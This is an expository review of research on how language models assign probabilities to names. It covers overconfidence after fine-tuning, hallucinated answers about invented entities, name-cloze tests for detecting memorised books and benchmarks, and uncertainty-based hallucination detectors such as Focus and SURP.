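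The true answer's first token can rank high and still be much less probable than the token the model chose. Across these errors, the true token had on average about 14 bits more surprisal than the chosen one for Mistral and about 15 bits more for Qwen, though the difference was only 5 bits in the chemist example. Many of the tokens ranked second to fifth were single letters, word fragments or punctuation rather than plausible names, so replacing the model's first choice with its second would seldom correct the error.

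*The Alignment Paradox* attributes the contrast between PopQA and TriviaQA to the popularity of the entities. That is probably part of the explanation, but the questions also differ in how they were written. PopQA fills fixed templates with database entries, while people wrote the TriviaQA questions and may have included more clues. The ranks cover only errors the model was nearly certain of, so they don't show where the true answer ranks when a model spreads its probability over many names.

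The study followed Llama 3.1 8B through the stages of Tülu 3, a post-training process with public intermediate versions, to find out which stage causes the overconfidence. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of responses in which a rater preferred one (preference training), and finally receives rewards for answers that a program can check. The third column below gives confident errors as a share of all confident answers, and the last gives the first-token entropy, converted to bits.

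| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Entropy at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 4% | 5.2 bits |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 4.1 bits |
| Preference training | 621 | 12% | 3.1 bits |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 852 | 13% | 2.8 bits |

The fall in entropy is equivalent to going from about 38 equally likely first tokens to about 7.

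The study's explanation centres on preference training. For each pair of responses, the common method known as direct preference optimization minimises

loss = ln(1 + e^(−βm))

The margin m measures how much this stage has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, and β is a constant. When βm is 2, the loss is 0.127, and when it is 4, the loss is 0.018. The loss keeps falling as the margin widens but never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it further, even if the model has learned nothing that supports either response.

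The researchers tested this idea by capping βm, with a lower cap where the original model was more uncertain. Mistral-7B made 1,615 confident errors before this training. After one pass through the preference data, it made 1,630 with the standard method and 1,591 with the cap. After eight passes, it made 2,409 with the standard method and 1,559 with the cap. The cap therefore prevents the increase in confident errors from prolonged preference training, but hardly reduces the overconfidence the model already had.

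Preference training can't explain the first increase in the Tülu models either, because confident errors quadrupled during supervised fine-tuning, before the model had seen any preference pairs. The study suggests that imitating a single reference answer penalises a model for spreading its probability across several answers. But pretraining also rewards a model for predicting the one token that comes next, and it usually leaves short answers well calibrated. So something else about the fine-tuning examples must matter, perhaps that they nearly always contain an answer.

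### Things that don't exist

A question that assumes its subject exists can also make a model less likely to abstain. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, tested this with 62,411 invented technical terms and names of events, works and places. They made these by recombining pieces of real ones, as in "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in the 3.4 billion documents of Dolma, the OLMo training text. Since nothing is known about these inventions, they counted any answer other than an abstention as a hallucination. The benchmark doesn't cover invented people.

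Jung and Gonen asked six open models about invented terms and names. The hallucination rate across the models was 33.4% when the question was what the term or name meant, and 16.2% when the question was whether it existed. "No" is a normal answer when asked whether something exists, but the normal answer to where an event took place is a place. The table shows hallucination rates for invented entities under four kinds of question.

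| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

The larger Llama hallucinated more than the smaller one on all four questions. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination rates mostly fell as size increased up to 14 billion parameters, then rose at 32 billion. Llama 3.1 8B also abstained relatively often on common things that do exist, so part of its low hallucination rate comes from a general tendency to decline to answer rather than from good judgement.

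Gemma 3 12B, when asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, placed this invented event in North Tarrytown, New York, and gave it a second name. Each part of the name may have been familiar to the model, which could have weakened any signal that the whole name was unfamiliar, but Jung and Gonen didn't examine the models' internal signals.

Across 64 combinations of model, question and dataset, abstention rates for invented things correlated at 0.78 with those for rare things and at only 0.31 with those for common ones. Models therefore seem to abstain on rare things much as they do on invented ones. This makes invented names a useful substitute for rare ones in tests of abstention, though such tests can't show how often a model's answers about real but rare things are right.

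Web search often helps chatbots abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. Jung and Gonen point out that it may help less with rare things that do exist, since a search can return a few matches without settling the question.

A model can decline to answer and still invent details in the same reply. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies in which a model had declined to answer, and 11 included false or made-up claims about something related.

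## Names as a test of whether a text was memorised

Names are hard to predict, so a model that correctly fills in a missing name when the passage gives no clue to it has probably memorised the passage. Researchers use this test to look for copyrighted books in undisclosed training data, or for benchmark questions that would inflate a model's scores.

The inference depends on an accurate estimate of how often a model would get the name right without having seen the text. Suppose a researcher masks 100 names in a book and a model restores 10. If it could guess 1.5% of such names, and each guess were independent, the chance of 10 or more correct answers would be about three in a million. If it could guess 10% of them, 10 correct answers would be the expected result. The guesses aren't independent, however, because a book keeps using the same names, so a model that always answers "John" will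 do well on any novel whose hero is called John.

### The name cloze

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) introduced the name cloze, a test named after fill-in-the-gap exercises called cloze tests. They used passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one person's name and no other named entity, and masked the name. In a passage from *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go to plant yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly identified the man as Okonkwo.

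The researchers took 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction. In the prompt, they told the model that it had seen the passage in training and had to guess even if it was unsure. The test needs only the model's written answer, so they could run it on OpenAI's models even though OpenAI didn't give outsiders those models' token probabilities.

They estimated the guessing rate in several ways. One of them tried the task and got nothing right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the data, would have been correct 0.6% of the time. BERT, a much smaller and older model, scored close to zero on nearly every book, but 13% on *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The researchers then found the novel in a public copy of BERT's training data. They couldn't check GPT-4's results this way.

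GPT-4 restored 98% of the names in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and 76% in the first Harry Potter novel. The averages for whole categories of books were far lower.

| Books | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Novels published before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Pulitzer Prize nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
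| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

Chang and colleagues also searched the web for ten-word strings from each book. The number of Google results correlated with GPT-4's accuracy at 0.74 for books published before 1928, which are out of copyright in the US, and at 0.37 for later books. They suspect that popularity explains both the copies online and the memorisation, since a popular book has more copies in the collections that developers train on. *Memorization* (2025) similarly reports that researchers can extract more of a book's text from a model if the book is popular.

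### Choosing words by their surprisal

The name cloze works only on texts with suitable names. Ravichander and colleagues extended it to any word that is hard to predict from context. They use BERT, a small reference model, to compute the probability of each token in a passage. They chose a small model because such models memorise less, so its probabilities should mostly reflect the context. They then select tokens whose log-probability is below −12 (about 17 bits of surprisal, if the logarithms are natural) or that rank below more than 2,000 alternatives in BERT's predictions, keeping at most ten per passage. One token they selected was "hexagon", in a sentence about how far someone is from the speaker's inner circle.

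The researchers can then use small chat models to filter the words, dropping any that these models can guess. The model under investigation is given the passage with one selected word masked at a time. If it restores at least two words, the researchers flag the passage as memorised, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess.

They tested this on 8,000 excerpts. About half came from popular books that the models had presumably memorised, and the rest from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. For comparison, they gave each model the first 50 words of an excerpt and measured how closely its continuation matched the original. In the table, the first figure is precision, the share of flagged excerpts that came from the popular books. The second is recall, the share of excerpts from those books that the method flagged.

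| Model | Character names | Low-probability words | Continuing the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2%, 75.3% | 81.9%, 61.8% | 56.8%, 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1%, 47.2% | 75.8%, 11.7% | 53.3%, 69.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.8%, 29.6% | 64.9%, 8.5% | 53.2%, 34.7% |

Flagging excerpts at random would give a precision of about 50%, so comparing continuations was hardly better than chance. For GPT-4, other improbable words were nearly as useful as names. The two weaker models restored enough names for many excerpts to be flagged, but seldom restored enough other words.

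The precision for names is less reassuring than it looks. These figures imply that GPT-4 restored at least two names in about 16% of the excerpts from 2023, which it can't have memorised. If each excerpt had ten masked names and the guesses were independent, it would have to guess about 7% of the names correctly, far above the 0.6% for "Mary". One likely reason is that the method masks one word at a time, so the model can copy a character's name if it occurs elsewhere in the excerpt. The original name cloze rules this out by using passages with no other names.

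Precision also depends on what share of the tested passages the model has seen. If only one in ten of the excerpts had come from the popular books, precision would have been about 34% with the same error rates.

The results on news were weaker. Ravichander and colleagues used 100 articles that the New York Times had listed in its lawsuit against OpenAI as memorised by GPT-4, and 100 CNN articles from 2023. When they selected words by the number of likelier alternatives, the test's precision on GPT-4 was 64.7% and its recall was 44%. The filter raised precision to 70%, but the test then flagged only about 20 articles, 14 of them correctly. Selecting words by probability gave a precision of 58.1%, or 54.8% with the filter. For GPT-3.5, no version of the test exceeded 54% precision, while comparing continuations reached 59.8%.

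### When a low probability is informative

A researcher who can see a model's token probabilities can also look for evidence that it wasn't trained on a text. A low probability for the words that actually occur is weak evidence where many words would fit. The chemist's surname was improbable only because thousands of surnames would fit. Jon Fosse's name had less surprisal but is better evidence, because the model gave almost all the probability to a different name, which a model that had memorised the sentence wouldn't do.

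Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Adaptive Pre-training Data Detection for Large Language Models via Surprising Tokens*, base their method, SURP, on this difference. They use only the positions, S, at which the model's entropy is below a threshold and the true token's probability is among the lowest k% in the passage. The score is the average log-probability of the true tokens at those positions:

score = (1/|S|) × Σ log P(true token | context)

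They classify the text as seen if the score is above a chosen cutoff. Fosse's name would count towards the score, but the chemist's wouldn't.

SURP works better with both conditions than with either alone. When Zhang and Wu tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on extracts from the middle of books, SURP had an AUROC of 0.649. This fell to about 0.56 with only the condition on probability and to about 0.52 with only the condition on entropy. Simple perplexity scored 0.616.

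On 32-word extracts from Wikipedia, SURP improved on the best existing method's score, from 0.678 to 0.868 for LLaMA-13B but only from 0.681 to 0.698 for Pythia-12B. The researchers searched for the thresholds that gave the best results, so a user who has to fix them in advance should expect somewhat lower scores.

The name cloze uses positions where a model that hadn't seen the text would have high entropy, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model memorised the text, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that it didn't. SURP instead uses positions where the model gives most of the probability to a few tokens, so a very low probability for the true token is evidence that the text is new to the model.

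### Names in translated books

In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) used translations to test whether models remember only a book's exact wording. They collected passages from 20 English novels and their published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. They also machine-translated the passages into six languages in which they could find no edition of these books, including Yoruba, Malagasy and Tahitian.

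The table shows how often GPT-4o restored a masked name, and how often it identified the book and its author from a passage that still contained the name.

| Text | Name restored | Book and author identified |
|---|---|---|
| English original | 38.6% | 92.3% |
| Published translations | 19.7% | 83.4% |
| New machine translations | 6.3% | 69.4% |

To estimate the guessing rate, Srivastava and colleagues ran the same tests on novels published in 2024. The models restored an average of 1.5% of the names and identified the book 0.1% of the time. GPT-4o's 6.3% on the new translations is higher, though part of the difference may be that it guesses better than the average model. GPT-4o can't have memorised the wording of translations produced after its training. If the difference is real, it must have used what it had learned about these books in other languages.

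Names also help models to recognise a book. Across all the models, masking the name reduced correct identifications from 63.8% to 33.6% for the English originals, and from 36.5% to 6.7% for the new translations. Results for the masked passages were similar to those for a separate set of passages that had never contained a character's name. The models could still identify about a third of the English passages from the remaining words.

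About 93% of the wrong answers in the name test were other names. In English, the most common were John (513 times), Tom (267), Elizabeth (260) and Harry (255). In each of the other nine languages, the most common was Hester, with counts from 424 in Spanish to 2,947 in Tahitian. This is probably Hester Prynne from *The Scarlet Letter*, which isn't one of the 20 novels. "Dimmesdale", another character in that book, was the fourth most common in Malagasy. But the prompt included a worked example that the paper doesn't reproduce. If Hester was the answer in that example, the models may have copied it.

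When models have to guess a name in someone else's novel, they seem to draw on existing books rather than on Elias, Mara and Elara, the stock names in their own stories. None of those names was among the four most common wrong answers in any language. Chang and colleagues found the same reliance on existing books in English. On books in the middle of the memorisation range, GPT-4's wrong answers were about four times as likely to be names from the books it had memorised best as names from the books it had memorised least (assuming the paper used natural logarithms).

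These habits can produce false evidence of memorisation. If researchers tested the same models on a Tahitian translation of *The Scarlet Letter*, the models would get many names right just by giving their usual answer, "Hester". A fair test would compare how often a model answers "Hester" on passages from that novel and on passages from other books.

### Names that a model can guess

A name that is rare in fiction may be easy to guess in another kind of text. In *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026), Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues applied the name cloze to scientific papers and Wikipedia articles. They compared texts from 2020, which they assumed the models had seen, with texts from late 2024 and early 2025, which were too recent for the models to have seen. Across six models, the test separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, close to chance.

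| Model | Older papers | Recent papers | Older Wikipedia | Recent Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.8% | 30.2% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 60.4% | 87.8% | 80.3% |

The table shows the share of masked names that each model restored. The two stronger models restored at least half the names even in recent papers, so a correct answer was almost no evidence that a model had memorised the paper. GPT-4's accuracy was only a few per cent in most novels it hadn't memorised.

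This is good evidence against using the name cloze on any text that contains a name, but it isn't a fair test of the original method. The passages could contain several names, and the others often help identify the missing one. The recent Wikipedia passages were newer versions of the same articles, so a model may well have seen much of their content. Each group also had only about 100 papers, too few to tell whether GPT-4o's 11-point lead on older papers was due to chance.

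Janicki and colleagues also masked every name in a passage at once, which removes most of these clues. All six models then restored a larger share of the names in older papers than in recent ones. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the shares were 45.8% and 36.2%. Some memory seems to be involved, but far too little to identify individual papers.

Words other than names can also be easy to guess. Ravichander and colleagues report slight evidence that GPT-4 had memorised ARC, a benchmark of school science questions. One of the words it restored was "photosynthesis", in a multiple-choice question about what the process produces. A pupil who had never seen the question might well guess it. When the researchers filtered out words that smaller models could guess, the share of words GPT-4 restored fell from 22.9% to 13.7%.

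Checking the answers by hand is slower but can catch such cases. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play by language models, needed stories that its six models hadn't memorised. The researchers tested every story with a name cloze and four other methods, then read each result that suggested memorisation. They found no actual memorisation. Some of the results came from names that models often guess, and others from scene headings that scripts repeat. The researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its masked names.

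### A famous book or a memorised text

A model can also restore a name because it recognises the book, without having memorised the passage. If a passage in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* names only one person, that person is probably Alice. A model that recognises the rabbit hole can give the right answer from a plot summary, so GPT-4's 98% on this book is weak evidence that it had memorised the text. Srivastava and colleagues raise this objection to the original test, and they balanced their own passages so that main characters didn't dominate. Minor characters make better tests because summaries seldom mention them.

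A model that recognises a book can also recall other facts about it. When Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to guess when a passage was first published, its average error was 0.6 years for the tenth of books with the highest name-cloze scores and 14.5 years for the tenth with the lowest. GPT-4 may have recognised the famous books and recalled their dates. Either kind of memory spoils a test of whether a model can date prose by its style, but the difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether a developer copied a book.

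Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tried to isolate the effect of the text itself. They tested six models on name clozes from 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that circulated as training data. Comparing the two halves directly would have mixed the effect of the text with that of popularity. Books3 has unusually many books from the early 2010s and few from after 2020, so the researchers used publication year as what economists call an instrumental variable. They used it to predict whether a book was in the collection, then compared accuracy between years with many Books3 titles and years with few.

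Being in Books3 raised GPT-4o's accuracy by an estimated 2.3 percentage points and GPT-3.5's by 2.8. Each model's average accuracy was about 11 to 12%. The effect was larger for less popular books, which makes sense if models can learn the names in popular books from quotations, reviews and study guides, but need the full text to learn those in obscure ones. This also means that a correct name from an obscure book is better evidence that the model saw the text than one from a popular book.

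However, most of the correct answers must have had some other source. Some could have come from other copies of the books, but guessing probably played a larger part than in the 2023 study, because the researchers masked places and organisations as well as people, and 71% of the books were non-fiction.

Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, calls the reported gain an artefact of the study's method and its narrow definition of performance. The second criticism is fair if the result is meant to measure how much pirated books improve a model in general, but it matters less for a test of memory, which is supposed to be narrow. The method has a weakness even as a test of memory, because publication year can affect accuracy in ways unrelated to Books3. A novel from 2022 has had less time than one from 2013 to appear in reviews and quotations, so models might be less accurate about its characters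 even if no developer had used Books3. Jia and Nagaraj got similar results when they controlled for the number of reviews and ratings on Goodreads, but this can only partly account for other online material about the books.

### Differences in date

Nearly all these studies use recent texts as their unseen examples, because a model can't have trained on a book that didn't yet exist. But recent texts also differ from older ones in subject, style and choice of names. A model that tends to answer "Elizabeth" or "Tom" will be right more often in classic novels than in new ones. Such guesses could explain some of the gap between the popular books and the 2023 books in the test by Ravichander and colleagues, who acknowledge that differences in date may have affected their results. Their news test has the further problem that the seen and unseen articles came from different outlets.

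A difference in date between seen and unseen texts can make detection look easier or harder. When Zhang and Wu compared texts from different periods instead of the same period, the AUROC rose from 0.688 to 0.756 for Wikipedia but fell from 0.793 to 0.734 for scientific papers.

One way to avoid the problem is to test a model on the same text before and after it trains on that text. Ravichander and colleagues did this with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that came out after GPT-3.5's training data ended. They masked low-probability words that a smaller model couldn't guess. GPT-3.5 restored 6.6% of them at first and 84.8% after the researchers fine-tuned it on the questions. The text was the same both times, so the increase must be due to the training. But fine-tuning on a small set of questions probably leaves a much stronger memory than training on them once among trillions of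 tokens, so this experiment doesn't show how often the method would detect text from ordinary training.

### What a failed test leaves open

A model that can't restore the names in a book may still have trained on it, since small models evidently retain fewer of these details. Jia and Nagaraj found an effect of Books3 on the larger Llama they tested but not on Llama 3.1 8B, their smallest model, although they think the two probably had much the same training data. In the Llama 2 family, the 70-billion-parameter model restored about seven times as many high-surprisal words as the 7-billion-parameter one.

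A model may also have stored a name that it doesn't produce in response to a particular prompt, as can happen with other facts. GPT-4o restored only 38.6% of the names in English passages from *OWL*, though it identified the books almost every time. Across all models, accuracy on English names rose from about 9% in passages of up to 50 tokens to about 33% in those of 100 or more, though the extra text may also have made the names easier to guess from context.

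Developers can also make the evidence harder to find. By May 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 no longer reproduced the New York Times articles word for word, as they had in the lawsuit's examples. Ravichander and colleagues think this was due to further training or a filter on the output, neither of which would remove the articles from the original training data.

In the fiction experiment, tests using masked names, other masked words and continuations each correctly identified some excerpts that the other two missed. Ravichander and colleagues recommend using token probabilities instead when they are available. On Llama 2 70B, a method that averages the probabilities of the least likely 5% of tokens had a precision of 99.5%, compared with 75.8% for character names. But its recall was only 10%, so it missed nine out of ten excerpts from books the model had presumably seen.

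## Token probability as a warning of an invented name

In tests of memorisation, if a model correctly produces a name that is hard to guess, that is evidence it has seen the text. Many hallucination detectors instead treat a low probability for a name as a sign that the name is false.

A detector of invented names compares the probabilities of names that appear in different places. It doesn't have to choose between two surnames for one chemist, so the chemist example doesn't rule it out, even though the true surname there was less probable than the wrong one the model would write. A model that knows who developed the theory of relativity writes "Einstein" with a surprisal near zero, while a model guessing at the chemist writes a surname with about 8 bits. If ignorance were the only source of surprisal, a cutoff between the two would catch most invented names. In running text, though, a true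 name can also have high surprisal, because the sentence could have gone on to mention something else.

### False details in ChatGPT's biographies

*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on individual words and phrases. Its dataset, HalluEntity, contains 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. An earlier project had split each biography into short claims and labeled them true or false. For example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" became a true claim about the date and a false one about the town. GPT-4o transferred these labels to the original text, and the researchers checked and corrected the result.

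This gave 18,785 labelled units, averaging 1.63 words each, and 15% of the units were hallucinated. The researchers call all of these units entities, but the units include words like "he" and "on", which count as correct.

| Kind of word | Share in hallucinated units |
|---|---|
| Numbers | 36.2% |
| Common nouns | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 28.9% |
| Person names | 13.4% |
| Prepositions and similar words | 11.7% |

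These rates count words, so a false unit of three words counts three times. Proper nouns were false about as often as common nouns, and less often than numbers. The low rate for person names is misleading, because every prompt supplied the name of the biography's subject. If half the person-name words repeated that name correctly, 26.8% of the others would be false.

Errors also became more common as sentences went on. The rate was 9% in the first six words, 25% in the middle and 36% in the last six, where a biography usually gives the new detail.

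Yeh and colleagues ran ChatGPT's finished biographies through 17 other models and recorded how probable each token was. The scores therefore measure how improbable ChatGPT's words are under a second model, which may have more or less information about the person. They compared five scores, and the table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random hallucinated unit above a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Precision and recall are for the cutoff that best balances the two.

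| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood (average surprisal) | 0.57 | 18% | 74% |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 17% | 86% |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.57 | 15% | 100% |
| Shifting attention to relevance | 0.67 | 26% | 51% |
| Focus | 0.78 | 38% | 66% |

Flagging units at random would give a precision of 15%, so surprisal was barely better than chance. Claim-conditioned probability compares each token with its ten most probable alternatives and gives the token a high score if the alternatives that contradict it have much of the probability. At its best cutoff, this method flagged everything.

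Shifting Attention to Relevance multiplies a token's surprisal by how much the sentence's meaning changes without it. This lowers the scores of unimportant words, but it also lowers those of some names. Removing only "Santa" or only "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" hardly changes the meaning, so neither word gets a high score.

Flagging errors by likelihood produced too many false alarms at the start of sentences, where many openings are possible and errors are rare, and missed too many errors at the end. In one biography, "Fernandinho began" scored higher than the later "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005". Computing the probabilities with a larger model made little difference. In most pairs of models from the same family, the scores changed by less than 0.01.

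All five methods did badly on biographies that contained few errors. Even Focus, the best of them, flagged true details such as "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale".

The benchmark is still hard for later detectors. *Enoki* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.776 for GPT-5.2 prompted to find the hallucinations, about the same as Focus. Smaller models trained specifically to detect hallucinations scored between 0.63 and 0.72.

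### How Focus corrects the probabilities

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2023) introduced Focus in *Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus*. It also uses a second model to read a finished text. The basic score for a token is

h = −ln P(token | context) + 2^H

where H is the entropy at that position in bits. The second term is therefore roughly the number of equally likely options. In the chemist sentence it would be about 520, while the first term would be 5.5 for a common surname and 9.2 for the true one. At such an open position, the basic score depends almost entirely on how many names would fit and hardly at all on which name is there.

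Focus changes this score in four ways. The simplest is to score only keywords, which are named entities and other nouns identified by a software tagger. A sentence's score is the average over its keywords, so words like "the" and "began" don't affect it.

The second change deals with repeated errors. A generated biography of the gymnast Mackenzie Caquatto twice mentions the 2012 Summer Olympics, where the biography wrongly places her. The second "2012" has a much higher probability than the first because the model can copy it. Focus therefore passes part of the suspicion from earlier keywords to later ones:

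total score = h + γ × Σ (attention share × total score of an earlier keyword)

The attention shares add up to 1 and measure how strongly the model draws on each earlier keyword when it predicts the current one. Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.9. Suppose the first mention has a total score of 12 and the second has a basic score of 1. If 80% of the second mention's attention goes to the first and 20% goes to a keyword with a score of 2, its total is 1 + 0.9 × (9.6 + 0.4) = 10. In a real example from the researchers, the score of a sentence that nearly repeated the one before it rose from 1.36 to 53.53.

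Focus scores can also build up when nothing is wrong. If every keyword has a basic score of 1 and attends only to the keyword before it, each total is 1 plus 0.9 times the previous total. The totals are then 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. This may be why Yeh and colleagues found that Focus raised more false alarms towards the end of sentences.

The third change compares a token only with others of the same type. Zhang and colleagues give the example "Caquatto was born in 1992", where the year is correct. The year had a low probability because the sentence could also have continued with a place, such as West Chester or Coral Springs. A person checking the year would compare it with other years and ignore the towns. The correction is

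P(token | context, type) = P(token | context) / Σ P(v | context)

where the sum runs over the tokens v of the right type. Suppose 1992 has a probability of 4% and all years together have 10%. The corrected probability is 40%, and the surprisal falls from 4.6 bits to 1.3. The 3.3 bits that disappear are the cost of continuing with a year at all, the same quantity as "some name comes next" in the earlier split of a name's surprisal.

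The correction lowers the surprisal of a wrong year by the same amount. If 1987 had a probability of 0.5%, its surprisal would fall from 7.6 bits to 4.3, still 3 bits higher than that of 1992. The correction makes years easier to compare with other kinds of detail, but it can't help when the model gives the wrong year a higher probability than the right one.

In practice, nobody can list every token that might begin a date or a place name. The researchers instead insert a label before each named entity to show its type, and keep only tokens with a probability above 1%. With a date label inserted, the three most probable continuations of "born in" were all related to dates, and the probability of "West" fell to 3%. The method depends on the tagger, which can make mistakes such as labelling the television drama "The Great Ambition" an organisation.

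The last change raises the probability of tokens that occur in few documents:

corrected P(token) = P(token) × idf(token) / Σ P(v) × idf(v)

Inverse document frequency (idf) is larger for a token that appears in fewer documents. If one token has a probability of 20% and an idf of 12, and its only competitor has 80% and an idf of 4, multiplying each probability by its idf and rescaling the results to sum to 100% raises the rarer token to 43%. This weighting compensates for rare strings, so it would help very little with an obscure person called John Smith, whose name is common.

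The researchers added these changes one at a time and tested them on 1,908 sentences written by GPT-3, using a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model to compute the probabilities. The first two columns give the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all cutoffs and has a maximum of 100. The last column gives the correlation with human ratings of whole passages.

| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation with ratings |
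|---|---|---|---|
| Basic score, all tokens | 82.1 | 47.2 | 0.51 |
| Keywords only | 83.0 | 45.8 | 0.56 |
| Plus suspicion from earlier keywords | 86.7 | 54.9 | 0.59 |
| Plus entity types | 88.9 | 65.1 | 0.77 |
| Plus token frequency | 89.8 | 65.7 | 0.77 |

Comparing within types gave the largest gain for true sentences, as one would expect if many false alarms occur because the text could have mentioned something else. Average surprisal under GPT-3, which wrote the text, did worse than the full method, with 83.2, 54.0 and 0.57. The way the probabilities are used evidently matters more here than which model they come from.

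The AUROC of 0.78 on HalluEntity probably has a different explanation. The formula that Yeh and colleagues give for Focus includes the keywords, the attention step and the frequency correction, but no comparison within types, which might explain some of the false alarms on true names. The keyword filter is especially helpful on HalluEntity because so many of the units are function words. If 80% of hallucinated units and 35% of correct ones contained a keyword, a rule that flagged every keyword without using any probabilities would have an AUROC of 0.725. Much of Focus's lead over plain surprisal may therefore come from separating nouns and names, which are false more often, from words like "he" and "on". That doesn't help to tell a false name from a true one.

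### Freedom of expression or missing knowledge

Entropy is high both when a model doesn't know a fact and when it could acceptably write many things. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) points out that entropy over tokens can't separate the two cases, because it ignores what the tokens mean. Fixing the entity type only partly reduces the number of acceptable options. After "She later worked with", the next words may have to be a person's name, but several names could be true.

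In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2025) compare models of different sizes to try to separate uncertainty caused by a missing fact from uncertainty caused by many acceptable continuations. Their model's distribution is similarly spread out at the screenwriter's name in a sentence about a film and at the start of a new sentence. A larger model is more likely to have learned who the screenwriter is, so its entropy should be lower at the name. More knowledge hardly narrows the choice of how to start a sentence, so the entropy there should stay about the same.

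They fit a curve to the entropies of the Pythia family, a set of models trained on the same text, and extend it to an imaginary model of infinite size. The level at which the curve flattens is their estimate of the uncertainty that no amount of knowledge would remove. The rest is the residual entropy:

residual entropy = entropy of the actual model − entropy of the infinitely large model

Suppose the entropies at one position are 8, 6 and 5 bits as the models grow, and the curve levels off at 1 bit. The largest model has 4 bits of residual entropy, which suggests that it is missing a fact. If the entropies were 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0 and levelled off at 5, the residual would be zero. Running every model each time would be slow, so the researchers trained a small 70-million-parameter model to predict the curve from the context.

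They use the result mainly to control how the program draws tokens. It keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a cutoff, discards the rest, and draws from those it kept. The cutoff is

cutoff = e^(−residual entropy / T)

with the entropy in natural units and T a setting that controls how much variety to allow. When T is 1, each bit of residual entropy halves the cutoff, so 4 bits would give about 6%. In the chemist sentence, that would leave 15 common surnames, all of them wrong. The method comes with a proof that the cutoff excludes false tokens, but the proof assumes that the most probable tokens are true.

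Residual entropy helps only a little in detecting false sentences. On three sets of true and false sentences, a classifier that used only the perplexity of a 6.9-billion-parameter model had an average score of 0.444 (a mix of accuracy and area under the precision–recall curve). Adding residual entropy raised it to 0.454. A classifier that used six measures from a large and a small model improved from 0.511 to 0.527 when the researchers added both residual entropy and the estimate for the infinite model.

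Extrapolation is particularly unreliable for very rare names. If the chemist's surname appears nowhere in the training text, a larger model can't learn it either, so the entropy will stay high at every size, just as it does when many different words would be acceptable. Chang, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that limited training data may keep even an infinitely large model from reaching the ideal distribution. Their small model may partly avoid the problem because it learns from similar contexts. It may have learned that entropy usually falls with model size where a surname comes next, and so predict a high residual for the chemist's surname too.

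### The first token of an invented name

Most of a name's surprisal usually falls on its first token, so invented names should be easiest to detect there. Snel and Oh (2025) tested this in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, using answers and summaries in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. They recomputed the token probabilities with the models that had written the texts, three versions of Llama 2 and one of Mistral.

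Entropy and perplexity had an AUROC close to 0.8 in every model for the first token of a hallucinated passage, but only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens. Once a model has written the start of an invented name, the rest is almost as predictable as it would be for a real one. The typical hallucinated passage had six to eight tokens, so an average over the passage would mix one informative token with several uninformative ones. HalluEntity averages over the tokens in each unit, which may have weakened the plain surprisal score.

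However, Snel and Oh compared these first tokens with correct tokens of every kind, most of which don't begin a name or introduce a new detail. The first token of a true name may also have high entropy, so an AUROC of 0.8 doesn't show how well entropy separates invented names from true ones. The result also varied a lot between individual answers. The annotations cover any statement that conflicts with a source document or has no support in it, not only statements that involve names.

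Short answers avoid much of this difficulty. When a user asks for a person's father and the model replies with only a name, there is nothing else the reply could be about, and nearly all the entropy at the first token reflects uncertainty about the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, turn it into a confidence score:

confidence = 1 − H / ln K

They take the K = 100 most probable tokens at the start of the answer, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and compute the entropy H using the natural logarithm. The score is 0 if all 100 tokens are equally probable and 1 if one token has all the probability. For the chemist's surname, the score would be 0 because the 100 most probable surnames are equally probable.

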